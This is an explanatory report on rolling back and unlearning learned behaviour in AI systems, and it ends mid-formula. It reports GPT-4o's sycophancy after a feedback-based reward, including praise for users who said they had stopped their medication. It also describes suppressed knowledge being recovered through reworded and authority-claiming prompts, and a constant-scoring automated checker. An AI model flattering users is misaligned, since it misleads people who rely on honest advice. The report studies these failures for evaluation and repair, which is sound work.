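# Testing whether a learned component of an AI system can be rolled back or unlearned without breaking what depends on it

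## What are rollback and unlearning, and how can they fail?

People sometimes want to remove something an AI system has learned, such as a private phone number from the training data, a poisoned memory or an unwanted behaviour. *Rollback* restores an earlier saved version of a model, prompt, tool setting or memory store. *Unlearning* changes a trained model to remove the effect of specified data, knowledge or behaviour. Cao and Yang coined the term "unlearning" in 2015, and most of the early work responded to privacy law, in particular the European Union's right to be forgotten. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) lists later uses, including the removal of copyrighted books, weapons knowledge and artistic styles. In each case, the operator wants to remove one thing without affecting how the rest of the system works.

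A minor case at OpenAI shows what this involves. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The company traced the habit to a reward it had used in training an optional personality, Nerdy. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, but during training the mentions also rose at nearly the same rate in samples without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI retired the personality, dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, which should make later models less prone to the habit. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added a written instruction against goblins to Codex, its coding agent. The instruction doesn't remove the habit from GPT-5.5, and OpenAI also published a command that strips out the instruction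 for users who liked the goblins.

### Where the learning sits

A neural network's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, and training adjusts them. At each step the training program takes a small batch of examples, measures the model's error on them and shifts the weights a little:

new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient over the batch)

The gradient is the rate at which the error changes as each weight changes, and η is the size of the step. *Fine-tuning* continues this process on a model that already works, using a smaller, more specific set of examples. Some fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an *adapter*, a small, detachable set of added weights (LoRA is a common kind). A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights from some stage of training. *Distillation* trains a new model on another model's outputs, so the new model can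 learn what the other learned without training on the original data.

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that handles hundreds of returns and condenses them into the rule that customers who received damaged goods within the last seven days qualify for express replacement. Suppose this rule is wrong and the shop running the agent wants to remove it.

If the rule arrived with last week's update, the shop can restore the previous version, but it loses everything else in the update, including whatever was good. If engineers fine-tuned the model on transcripts that follow the rule, the rule is spread through the weights along with everything else the model learned, so there is no separate entry to delete. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) makes this point by saying that a model is not a database. If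 the agent wrote the rule into its own memory, a store of text outside the network that it consults before acting, somebody can find the line and delete it, but its effects may remain. What the agent reads shapes what it does, and what it does shapes what it writes next, so by Du's account one bad write can pollute the store for many steps. A deleted record can also survive in a summary that the agent built from it, as *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) demonstrates.

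One lesson may be stored in several of these places at once. *Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation* (2026) proposes an agent that keeps new facts as written notes and later moves the valuable ones into its weights by fine-tuning. Deleting a note would then leave the copy in the weights. Adapters make the weights a little easier to manage. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) rightly counts them as a separate store from the base model, and an operator can detach one to get the old weights back. But as with last week's update, this may also remove other lessons worth keeping.

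Researchers have worked less on removing things from agents than on adding them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classifies 435 works on the lasting state of agents and finds them concentrated on accumulating and retrieving that state. It calls rollback the rarest capability.

### What a complete removal would be

The *forget set* is the data or knowledge to remove, and the *retain set* is what to keep. Judging the result also requires a *reference model*, which is the model that would exist if the forget set had never been learned, or the best available stand-in for it.

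Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the formal version. Let D be the training data and F the forget set, a part of D. The retain set is then D∖F, everything in D except F. Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the batches), so two runs on the same data give slightly different models, and any comparison has to be between whole spreads of possible models. Write U for the model that comes out of the unlearning procedure, V for the model that comes out of retraining from scratch on D∖F, and L(·) for the probability distribution of either. Unlearning is *exact* if, for every D and every F,

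L(U) = L(V)

That is, the procedure produces each possible model exactly as often as retraining would. Unlearning is *approximate* if

Dist(L(U), L(V)) ≤ τ

where Dist is some chosen measure of how far apart two distributions are and τ is the tolerance, the largest gap one will accept. Dist may compare weights, or it may compare behaviour, such as the answers to a fixed collection of prompts. Yoon and colleagues allow many choices of Dist, but the baseline is always retraining without F.

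A popular choice borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one person's data. For every set S of possible models it requires

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[V ∈ S] + δ

and the same again with U and V swapped. Here ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small extra allowance on top. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, for instance, no outcome may be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. Setting both to zero gives back exact unlearning. For neural networks the only known way to get there is to retrain the model or parts of it, according to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), the report on a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. It adds that for the cheaper methods nobody generally knows what ε and δ are.

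Some unlearning methods roll a model back and retrain it from there. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced a scheme that divides the training data among several small models and saves each model before it sees a new slice of data. To delete an example, an engineer restores the last save before that example's slice and retrains only that small model. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) applied a similar method to ordinary language models of up to 2.8 billion weights. The method returns to a clean checkpoint and replays the rest of the run with the same order, random seeds and step sizes, but with blanks in place of the deleted examples. The result matched a separately run reference bit for bit. This works only if the original run kept the necessary records, and it usually takes a lot of compute. Deleting one example from a random point in a single-pass run means replaying half the run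 on average, and deleting twenty means replaying 95% of it. The experiments also showed that training without the deleted examples can produce different models, since packing the remaining examples into fresh batches gave different weights.

An unlearned model should still answer questions about the forget set correctly if a model retrained without that set does. Triantafillou and colleagues explain this with a memorisation score, which is the chance that a model trained with an example predicts its label, minus the chance that a model trained without it does. A cat photograph labelled "chair" scores high because no model would predict that label without training on the example. An ordinary cat photograph with the correct label scores near zero, and deleting it should change almost nothing.

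They argue that unlearning a behaviour requires a stricter reference, a model trained without *any* example of the behaviour, including examples missing from the forget set. They cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods designed for a complete list of the bad examples failed catastrophically when given only part of it.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training with and without a given example can lead to practically the same weights, because a different batch can produce practically the same gradient. They compare this to a Lego castle made of borrowed bricks. If one friend asks for a brick back, an identical brick from another friend would do, and the castle would look the same. They conclude that only an auditable record of the procedure can support a claim of unlearning. Testing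 the model is still worthwhile because it can reveal differences from the reference, but it cannot certify that the data played no part.

The reference model is often unavailable because few can afford to retrain a large language model just for comparison. As a substitute, Yoon and colleagues suggest repeating only the fine-tuning stage without F, retraining at a smaller scale, or using the strongest checkpoint from before F was added, which is also the model that a rollback would restore. They ask researchers to state what the substitute fails to capture.

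### What else goes by the name

Much of the research on "unlearning" in language models has a different aim. Yoon and colleagues classify this research by intent, and the shop's false rule can illustrate their categories.

*Likelihood suppression* makes the unwanted words less probable. Its simplest form, gradient ascent, changes the minus in the training step above to a plus, so that the error on the forget set grows. *Obfuscation* distorts the network's internal signals on the topic, so a customer who asks about damaged goods gets a vague or garbled answer. *Editing* writes in a replacement, such as a fourteen-day rule. *Refusal* training teaches the model to reply that it doesn't know. *Inference-time intervention* leaves the weights unchanged and adds a filter to the running system's outputs or an instruction to its prompt. OpenAI's fix for Codex is an example. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge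 that the categories overlap, and a single product may combine several.

None of the five methods is guaranteed to produce a model like one that never saw the data. Bogen and colleagues call such methods *suppression*, and the word fits whenever a model stops showing something that is still stored in it. They add that neither removal nor suppression ensures the other. A model retrained after every record of a phone number has been deleted can still produce that number, because it has learned from other records what phone numbers look like. An output filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman probably has to recognise Spiderman, so the system keeps the knowledge even if the model inside it has none.

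Researchers disagree about what "unlearning" means. In 2026, Yoon and colleagues proposed reserving "machine unlearning" for the deletion of a specified set of data. The same year, Triantafillou and colleagues proposed calling that "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour. Readers therefore have to check which meaning is intended when the term appears without a definition.

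Suppression may well be enough. If the only harm is that customers hear about a replacement they can't have, an instruction in the prompt deals with it. Suppression would not be enough if a law required the removal of someone's records, or if other people would get the weights and train them further.

### Too little removed, or too much

*Residue* is any influence of the unwanted material that remains after a removal. *Collateral damage* is the loss of abilities or memories that the operator meant to keep. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) defines collateral damage more narrowly, counting a loss only if retraining without the forget set would have avoided it. People disagree about whether a general skill that came from the forget set should survive.

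Suppose the shop's engineers try to remove the false rule from the model's weights. They ask the repaired model 100 questions meant to elicit the rule and 100 about other shop policies. Then they train it a little more on unrelated transcripts and repeat the first 100 questions. The figures here are invented.

| Outcome | False rule given | False rule given after further training | Other policies right |
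|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, for comparison | 4 | 5 | 92 |
| Clean removal | 4 | 5 | 92 |
| Hidden but present | 4 | 70 | 92 |
| Removed with damage | 4 | 5 | 61 |
| Hidden with damage | 4 | 70 | 61 |

The reference model gives the false rule four times because many real shops have a similar rule, so a model can guess it. Every repaired model matches the reference model on direct questions. Yoon and colleagues report that failure on direct questions is the most common sign of success in published evaluations. But the hidden rule appears only after the further training, and the damage appears only in answers to the questions on other policies.

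Both checks are necessary. An unmodified model would pass the test on other policies while keeping the false rule, and a model whose weights had been replaced with random numbers would pass every test for the false rule but be unable to answer anything else. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, therefore describe the task as showing both that the forget set is gone and that the retain set is still there.

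Unlearning methods differ in how much target knowledge they remove and how well they preserve the model's other abilities. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six methods on three open models with 8 to 32 billion weights, and scored forgetting, resistance to recovery and general reasoning separately. On the smallest model, gradient ascent cut accuracy on direct questions about the target facts by 72%, while a method that shifts the network's attention away from key words cut it by under 6%. Across the experiments, one method preserved nearly all of the model's reasoning ability but left the target knowledge in place, while another removed more of the knowledge but also a good part of the reasoning ability. Qian and colleagues found it hard for any method to do well on all three scores at once.

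Both failures can start with a badly chosen forget set. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's training data for goblins and gremlins, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Filtering only for goblins and gremlins would have left much of the habit in the data, and filtering for every creature would have removed the legitimate mentions of frogs. *Confess What You Know* (2026) measured the effect of such errors on unlearning by gradient ascent. When the forget set covered only part of what a model had memorised, the rest remained. Adding data that the model had never seen removed nothing extra, but the additional updates overlapped heavily with what the model needed for the retain set, and its general performance fell severely.

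## Does restoring an earlier version bring the old behaviour back?

With a rollback, the operator doesn't have to choose a forget set, because everything the update changed is restored. But the operator needs a saved version worth restoring, and the rollback doesn't affect anything outside that version. Both limits mattered in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

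### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that users quickly noticed ChatGPT praising almost anything, even when they wrote that they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) recounts that when somebody jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. This behaviour, in which a model flatters its users or agrees with them at the expense of honest advice, is usually called *sycophancy*.

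OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of what happened next. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to soften the behaviour quickly. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The prompt change was only a stopgap. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's answers less than further training does.

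The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said more simply that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

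Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's fixed test sets and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users gets the new version while the rest keep the old one. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users liked it. A rollback has to be tested for the fault that prompted it, and none of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. If OpenAI had used only those tests on the restored version, it could not have confirmed that the flattery was gone.

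ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may also have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI found cases in which memory made it worse, but had no evidence that this happened in general. Restoring the old model would not by itself remove notes that ChatGPT had saved during those few days, and OpenAI does not mention removing them separately in its account.

The rollback restored the old behaviour, but that behaviour included some of the same sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff called the withdrawn version HH and the restored version GG. GG dated from late March and was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. If OpenAI had gone back further, it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

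Reducing sycophancy further took new training. For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI scored sample answers for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on a fixed test, against 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. We can't work out from these figures how much the rollback itself achieved, because OpenAI published no comparable scores for HH and GG.

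OpenAI also changed how it approves updates. It said it would treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, add sycophancy to its pre-launch tests, give hands-on testing more weight and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In October 2026, it revised GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers, and published a before-and-after comparison. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the revised model made more factual errors on all six of the company's measures and that its score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. The announcement included no comparison for flattery, so outsiders could see some of the update's side effects but couldn't tell whether it had made the answers less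 flattering.

### Rehearsing a rollback

In *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*, Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, advises customers to automate the rollback of an agent, rehearse it every quarter and aim to finish within five minutes. AWS recommends rehearsing because a procedure written six months ago and never run may not work.

A rehearsal like this shows that the old version can go back into service. A *rollback drill* also measures how that version behaves once it is there. For the shop whose agent learned a false rule about express replacements, a drill might go like this:

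1. Name the baseline, a version that the team has examined and judged good. AWS warns against simply taking the previous version, which might have gone live an hour ago. Save its prompt, tool settings and memory, and its weights if the shop has them.
2. Fix a *probe set*, the collection of test tasks that every later step will reuse, and decide how to score each task. The shop would include returns of damaged goods, questions about its other policies and some ordinary conversation.
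3. Run the unchanged agent on the probe set twice. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so a few tasks will turn out differently. The share that does is the noise.
4. Make a change in a copy of the system with invented customers, and run the probe set again. The change has to be big enough to alter some outcomes, otherwise undoing it proves nothing.
5. Undo the change with the procedure that staff would use in an emergency, and time it.
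6. Run the probe set once more and compare every task with its result before the change. If differences are no more common than in step 3, the drill has found no failure.
7. List what the agent did while the change was live, such as messages it sent, orders it altered and notes it saved.

The choice of probe set can determine the result, as Anthropic found in April 2026. The company had added a line limiting the length of answers to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. They removed the line four days after releasing it, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Two other faulty changes had reached different groups of users on different dates,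 so the combined effect looked like a vague general decline, and at first the company struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation. A drill avoids this confusion by making one change at a time.

The baseline also needs watching, because teams replace it from time to time and small losses can add up. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, works out by how much. Let t be the largest loss that the team accepts when it compares an update with the current baseline, and let b₁, b₂ and so on be the largest losses it accepted each time it replaced the baseline. If every test gave the right verdict, then

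quality now ≥ quality of the first baseline − (t + b₁ + b₂ + … + b_K)

where K is the number of replacements. With a tolerance of two points everywhere and five replacements, an agent could pass every test and still be 12 points worse than the original. The sum holds only if the team keeps the same measure of quality and the same mix of tasks throughout. Keeping the first baseline, and occasionally testing against it directly, would reveal the accumulated loss.

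### Stored copies and reconstructed ones

Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, carried out most of this drill on a customer-service agent. They were interested in platforms that improve their own agents without a human. Software on such a platform reads records of an agent's failures, writes a change, has an automated checker approve it and releases it. They defined three quantities to help decide which changes the platform could safely make.

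*Restoration fidelity* measures how much of the old behaviour an undo brings back:

ρ = (probe tasks with the same outcome after the undo as before the change) ÷ (all probe tasks)

*Blast radius* measures how far the change reached while it was live:

β = (probe tasks whose outcome differed while the change was live) ÷ (all probe tasks)

The third quantity, *re-approval*, is either 0 or 1. It is 0 if the platform kept the old version, because software can then restore it. It is 1 if nobody kept it, because someone or something then has to write an undo, which needs approval like any other change.

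Re-approval matters because the checker that must approve the rollback is the one that approved the mistake. Wang and Qi examined a language-model checker on their own platform that was supposed to give lower scores to training sets dominated by a few kinds of task. In its working configuration, it gave a score of 0.250 in all 40 runs, however lopsided the data, and reported no error. An operator who relied on a checker like that to approve a repair would learn nothing from its score.

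The experiments used the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, calls tools and changes a database of bookings. The agent passes a task if the database ends up in the correct state, though in a few cases what it told the customer is also checked. There were 50 tasks, 30 for developing changes and 20 for testing them, and the original agent solved just over half. All the changes were edits to the agent's system prompt.

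| Comparison | Probe tasks | Measure | Result | Unchanged agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored prompt put back | 20 test tasks | Fidelity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| First regenerated undo | 30 training tasks | Fidelity | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Second regenerated undo | 30 training tasks | Fidelity | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Third regenerated undo | 30 training tasks | Fidelity | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Three changes while live | All 50 tasks | Blast radius | 0.24, 0.28, 0.24 | 0.08 |

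The last column gives the noise floor, measured by running the original agent twice. Restoring the stored prompt brought fidelity to exactly that level, as expected, since the restored text is identical to the original. This result shows that the measurement works and gives a baseline for the other undos. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.038 to +0.038, so a small shortfall remains possible.

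To find out what happens without a stored copy, Wang and Qi hid the old prompt and asked their prompt-writing software to produce an undo. It wrote three, which averaged 0.16 below the noise floor. None of them brought back the original behaviour, although their pass rates of 57%, 52% and 52% were fairly close to the original's 62%, a gap too small to be statistically significant. Two agents can solve a similar number of tasks while solving different ones, so an operator who compared only average scores could easily have missed the difference.

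This is good evidence that a regenerated undo can fail, but weak evidence of how often that happens. The three undos were close rewrites of one another, so the experiment in effect tested only one kind. It measured the undos on the training tasks and the stored copy on the test tasks, though it compared each with its own noise floor. The platform's checker also rejected all three undos, so the figures show what would have happened if one had been deployed.

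The three changes that Wang and Qi deployed altered the outcomes of 17% of tasks, beyond what noise would explain. Twenty outcomes went from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass, so the average pass rate barely moved here either. Restoring the old prompt returns service to normal for the next customer, but it doesn't recover bookings that customers have already lost.

Wang and Qi tested no changes to weights. They class restoring a saved adapter as a plain write, like restoring a saved prompt, but this follows from their definition and not from a measurement. The same weights in the same software should give the same behaviour. An operator who fine-tuned a model in place and kept no checkpoint has no saved version to restore, as with the regenerated undo, and can only try to train the change away.

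Many operators don't hold the weights of the model they use. They rent it from a provider and request it by name, and the provider may change which model that name refers to. This may have happened with GPT-5. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared its own tests of GPT-5 and GPT-4o, run in early October 2025, with another team's mid-August results on the same benchmark. GPT-4o behaved much as before, while GPT-5's good and bad behaviours had completely reversed. The comparison can't establish why, but the steady results for GPT-4o make differences in the two teams' testing a less likely explanation. An operator that had recorded "GPT-5" as the version to go back to would have had no stored copy to restore.

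Providers also retire models. OpenAI tried to phase out GPT-4o in August 2025, brought it back for paying subscribers after protests, and permanently removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, as National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* reported.

### How many probe tasks are enough

Twenty probe tasks are too few to catch a small failure. If each task counts only as "same" or "different", one changed outcome moves fidelity by five percentage points, so the test can't measure a smaller change.

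Imagine that a restored agent behaves differently from the original on 5% of the tasks it might meet, and leave noise aside for a moment. The chance that a random set of 20 probe tasks contains none of these is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So more than a third of such drills would show perfect fidelity. At the usual 95% confidence, 20 unchanged tasks are compatible with a failure rate as high as nearly 14%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 unchanged tasks, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. Wang and Qi get the same 59 for the related problem of showing that a checker wrongly approves no more than 5% of failed tasks.

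Noise makes a faulty undo harder to detect. Suppose the unchanged agent gives a different outcome on 5% of tasks by chance, and a faulty undo raises this to 10%. On 20 tasks, a perfect undo would produce one changed outcome on average and the faulty one would produce two. But the perfect undo would show two or more changes about 26% of the time, and the faulty one would show one or none about 39% of the time. A single 20-task drill is therefore weak evidence of whether the undo worked. Catching the faulty one four times out of five, with a false alarm no more than one time in 20, would take roughly 150 to 200 tasks, even if the operator already knew the noise level exactly.

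Running the same 20 tasks more often is a poor substitute for adding tasks. In the airline experiments, the four runs of a task usually agreed, so extra runs mostly repeated the first result. Wang and Qi first measured blast radius on 20 tasks, found the noise floor too uncertain and moved to 50. They report that adding tasks helped but adding runs per task did not.

A small drill can still show that the procedure runs and catch a large failure. The worst of the three regenerated undos changed a quarter of the outcomes, and the chance of missing a failure that size on 20 tasks is about 0.3%. For a rare but serious fault, writing probe tasks aimed at it makes more sense than hoping a random selection of tasks will expose it.

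### What the restored version returns to

A perfectly restored version can still misbehave if its surroundings have changed. Suppose the shop's agent worked under the false rule for a week before the staff put back the old prompt. During that week, the agent saved notes about customers it had promised replacements to and marked orders in the shop's database as approved. Forty parcels went out, and the delivery company changed its courier booking form. Although the old prompt is restored word for word, the agent reads the new notes, finds the approved orders and fills in the new form incorrectly. The prompt also contains nothing about the 40 parcels already sent.

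What a rollback restores depends on what the checkpoint contains. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 12 systems that save and restore agents into three groups. Some save the agent's conversation and its progress through a task. Some save the files it is working on. The most thorough save the entire computing environment, including running programs. None saves external systems such as mailboxes, payment systems and other companies' databases.

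A rollback can cause problems when it combines related parts from different times, even if each part is an accurate copy, because those parts never existed together. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that repairs a file, tests it and notes that the tests passed. If a rollback restores the old file but keeps the note, the agent may submit the unrepaired file as tested.

To measure how common such mismatches are, Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems, for a total of 1,735 runs. They restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run and looked for discrepancies that could affect the task's result. In 67% of runs, the checkpoint had left out something inside the system that the agent needed later and that had since changed. In 28%, the restored parts contradicted one another. In 11%, something outside the system had changed and made the restored information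 wrong. The one system that saved the whole environment avoided the first two problems but not the third. The tasks were benchmarks restored at arbitrary points, and most of the discrepancies might do no harm in practice, but the results show that mismatches are a normal result of restoring an agent partway through its work.

Behaviour after a restore also varies by chance. In 68% of runs, the agent did something materially different when it continued from the restored checkpoint, even though nothing relevant around it had changed. This was more likely when the checkpoint didn't specify the next step, such as whether to inspect a file or modify it first. Spelling out the remaining steps in the checkpoint should therefore make behaviour more repeatable, as should recording an actual date instead of the word "now".

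A restored agent may also have no record of actions it has already taken, so it might repeat a payment or lose track of an order. This happened in only 2% of the runs, but few of the benchmark tasks involved lasting actions in the outside world. Wu and colleagues therefore built 96 small workflows that each included a payment, a message or a change to some resource, and interrupted them between the action and the saving of the record. Recovery went wrong in 90 of the 96 when the agent acted before saving, and in 93 when it saved before acting. In the second case, the agent skipped actions it had never carried out. Changing the order doesn't help, so recovery needs support from the outside service. For example, a payment service can accept each payment number only once, so that a repeated request has no further effect.

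Several designs try to restore more of the system together. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns an agent's working context and its computing environment to the same checkpoint, and keeps a separate record of the failed attempt for the agent to use on its next try. *ChronoMem* (2026) saves versions of an agent's whole long-term memory. Restoring one also discards every good note written since, and avoiding that loss requires repairing the memory selectively. Lonkar suggests that a complete recovery package may need the previous configuration, the versions of all tools, whether the old software can read the current memory, the settings that decide which requests go where, and any steps for converting stored data. Lonkar has not tried this framework on a working agent, but the shop could use the list to decide what to save in the first step of its drill.

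The shop can only compensate for what has already happened outside the system, by recalling the parcels or by letting customers keep them and correcting the accounts. Some actions can't be compensated for, and Lonkar recommends identifying these before a change goes live and restricting them more tightly. Releasing the change gradually also limits how many customers it affects, and AWS suggests starting with 5–10% of traffic. If a change alters 17% of the outcomes it touches, as in the airline experiments, releasing it to 5% of traffic would alter fewer than 1% of all outcomes.

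## Has the knowledge gone, or is it only hidden?

After a rollback, an operator can compare the restored version with the saved one. Unlearning, however, produces new weights, and nobody can tell what the model still knows by reading them. Testers have to infer it from the model's behaviour. Their methods range from asking plain questions, rewording them and collecting many answers to each, to examining the network's internal signals or training the model a little further. Stronger tests tend to reveal more remaining knowledge, but they also raise the risk that the tester has supplied the knowledge they find.

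### Direct questions

A real fact may appear in many places in a model's training data, so it is hard to tell what the model would have learned without one of them. *TOFU* (the Task of Fictitious Unlearning; Maini, Lipton and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using invented facts about 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers for each. A researcher fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs, then tries to remove what it learned about two, ten or 20 of the authors. The reference model is a second copy fine-tuned only on the remaining authors.

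TOFU's main score, *forget quality*, compares the probabilities that the two models give to fixed answers. For each question about a removed author, the researcher takes a paraphrase of the correct answer and several similar but wrong ones, and computes the *truth ratio*:

R = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) ÷ P(correct answer)^(1/length)

Length is the number of tokens, which are words or word fragments. The exponent keeps long answers from scoring low just for being long. If the correct answer gets 0.8 and the wrong ones average 0.2, R is 0.25 and the model clearly favours the correct answer. If the model doesn't know the answer, R should be near 1.

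Each model now has one value of R per question. For each model, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test calculates the share of questions with R below any given value, then finds the widest gap between the two models' shares. It then gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that wide if both sets of values came from the same distribution. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) defines forget quality as this p-value, though some papers report its logarithm. A p-value near 1 means the test found no difference between the unlearned model and the reference.

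However, a small test can miss differences. With the 40 questions about two authors, the curves can be 30 percentage points apart and the p-value will still be above 0.05, the usual threshold. With 400 questions, the largest gap that can go undetected is just under ten points. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) also found that the result depends heavily on whether the researcher uses the original wording of the correct answer or a paraphrase. We also can't infer from a low probability for one fixed sentence what the model would write if the question were worded differently.

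None of the methods that Maini and Lipton's team tried in 2024 unlearned effectively. Newer methods score close to 1, so it matters whether a high score means the knowledge is gone or only hidden.

### Reworded questions

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, August 2026) examined this by applying six unlearning methods to one model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with three billion weights that had learned all of TOFU. The researchers were from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and Microsoft Research publicised the study in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* on 30 November 2026.

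Two of the methods leave the weights unchanged and add either trained input vectors or examples with wrong answers to the prompt. Both did poorly even on direct questions, with forget quality of 0.266 and 0.405 for two removed authors, and 0.006 or less for 20. The trained-vector method hardly changed on the measure its inventors had used, going from 64.1% to 59.5%, so the choice of measure alone could have hidden the failure.

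The other four change the weights. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) lowers the probability of the forget-set answers relative to the original model, and is less destructive than plain gradient ascent. SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO. AltPO also rewards plausible alternative answers. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) distorts the network's internal signals on the topic to be forgotten.

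Gupta and colleagues asked each of these four models 40 questions about two authors targeted for removal. A separate language model reworded every question in eight styles, including role-play, hypothetical questions, multiple choice and sentence completion, and revised the versions that failed. Another language model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

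| Model | Forget quality | Answers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

By this measure, unlearning reduced recovery by only 3 to 15 percentage points, and about three in four answers were still recoverable after the method with near-perfect forget quality. Multiple-choice questions recovered 45% to 70% of answers, while prompts that claimed authority or permission recovered 82.5% to 90%. The four methods also leaked on different questions, with a correlation of at most 0.29 between any two. Hard questions collected from one unlearned model may therefore miss the weak points of another.

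Plain translation led to leaks much less often. When Gupta and colleagues asked the questions in seven other languages without any special framing, 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) counted as leaks. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because these replies were scored with a different rule, based on shared words, and nobody had checked its threshold against human judgement.

It is unclear how far we can trust the larger figures. A human checked ten of the judge's decisions and agreed with seven. In one case, the model said that an author's father was an architect and his mother a journalist, when the correct answer was a florist and a game developer. The judge gave this a score of 0.739. The judge's scores correlated strongly with word overlap (0.924), but *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) found that word overlap can also give high scores to answers that get the fact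 wrong. TOFU's answers are full sentences in which only a few words state the fact, so a wrong answer can share most of its words with the correct one.

More seriously, the paper reports no result for a model that never learned about these authors. Its main example of recovered knowledge is that an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model that had never heard of him might well guess from his name. The study does show that a model can have high forget quality and still give many correct answers under pressure, but it can't show how many of those answers came from remaining knowledge and how many from guessing.

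Unlike a reworded question, which still asks for the fact itself, a *multi-step question* asks for something that depends on the fact. For example, the shop whose agent learned a false rule about express replacements could ask its repaired model what to offer a customer whose mug arrived broken on Tuesday. The model might still apply the rule even if it avoids stating it. Gupta and colleagues leave such questions to future work.

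### Many answers to one question

Benchmarks usually take one answer per question with randomness turned off, so the model always picks the most probable next token. Most chatbot users get answers with some randomness. If a supposedly removed fact is only the second most probable answer, it will never appear in such a test, but some users will see it.

Small probabilities also add up. If a model reveals a phone number in 2% of its answers to a certain question, the chance of at least one leak in 100 answers is

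1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Reisizadeh and colleagues turned this into a measure called leak@k. Let S₁ to S_k be scores between 0 and 1 for how fully each of k answers reveals the removed fact. Then

leak@k = the expected value of the highest score among S₁, …, S_k

If every answer simply counts as a leak or not, this is the probability that at least one of the k answers leaks. Testers can estimate it more steadily by collecting more answers than they need. If c of n answers leak, the estimate is

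1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

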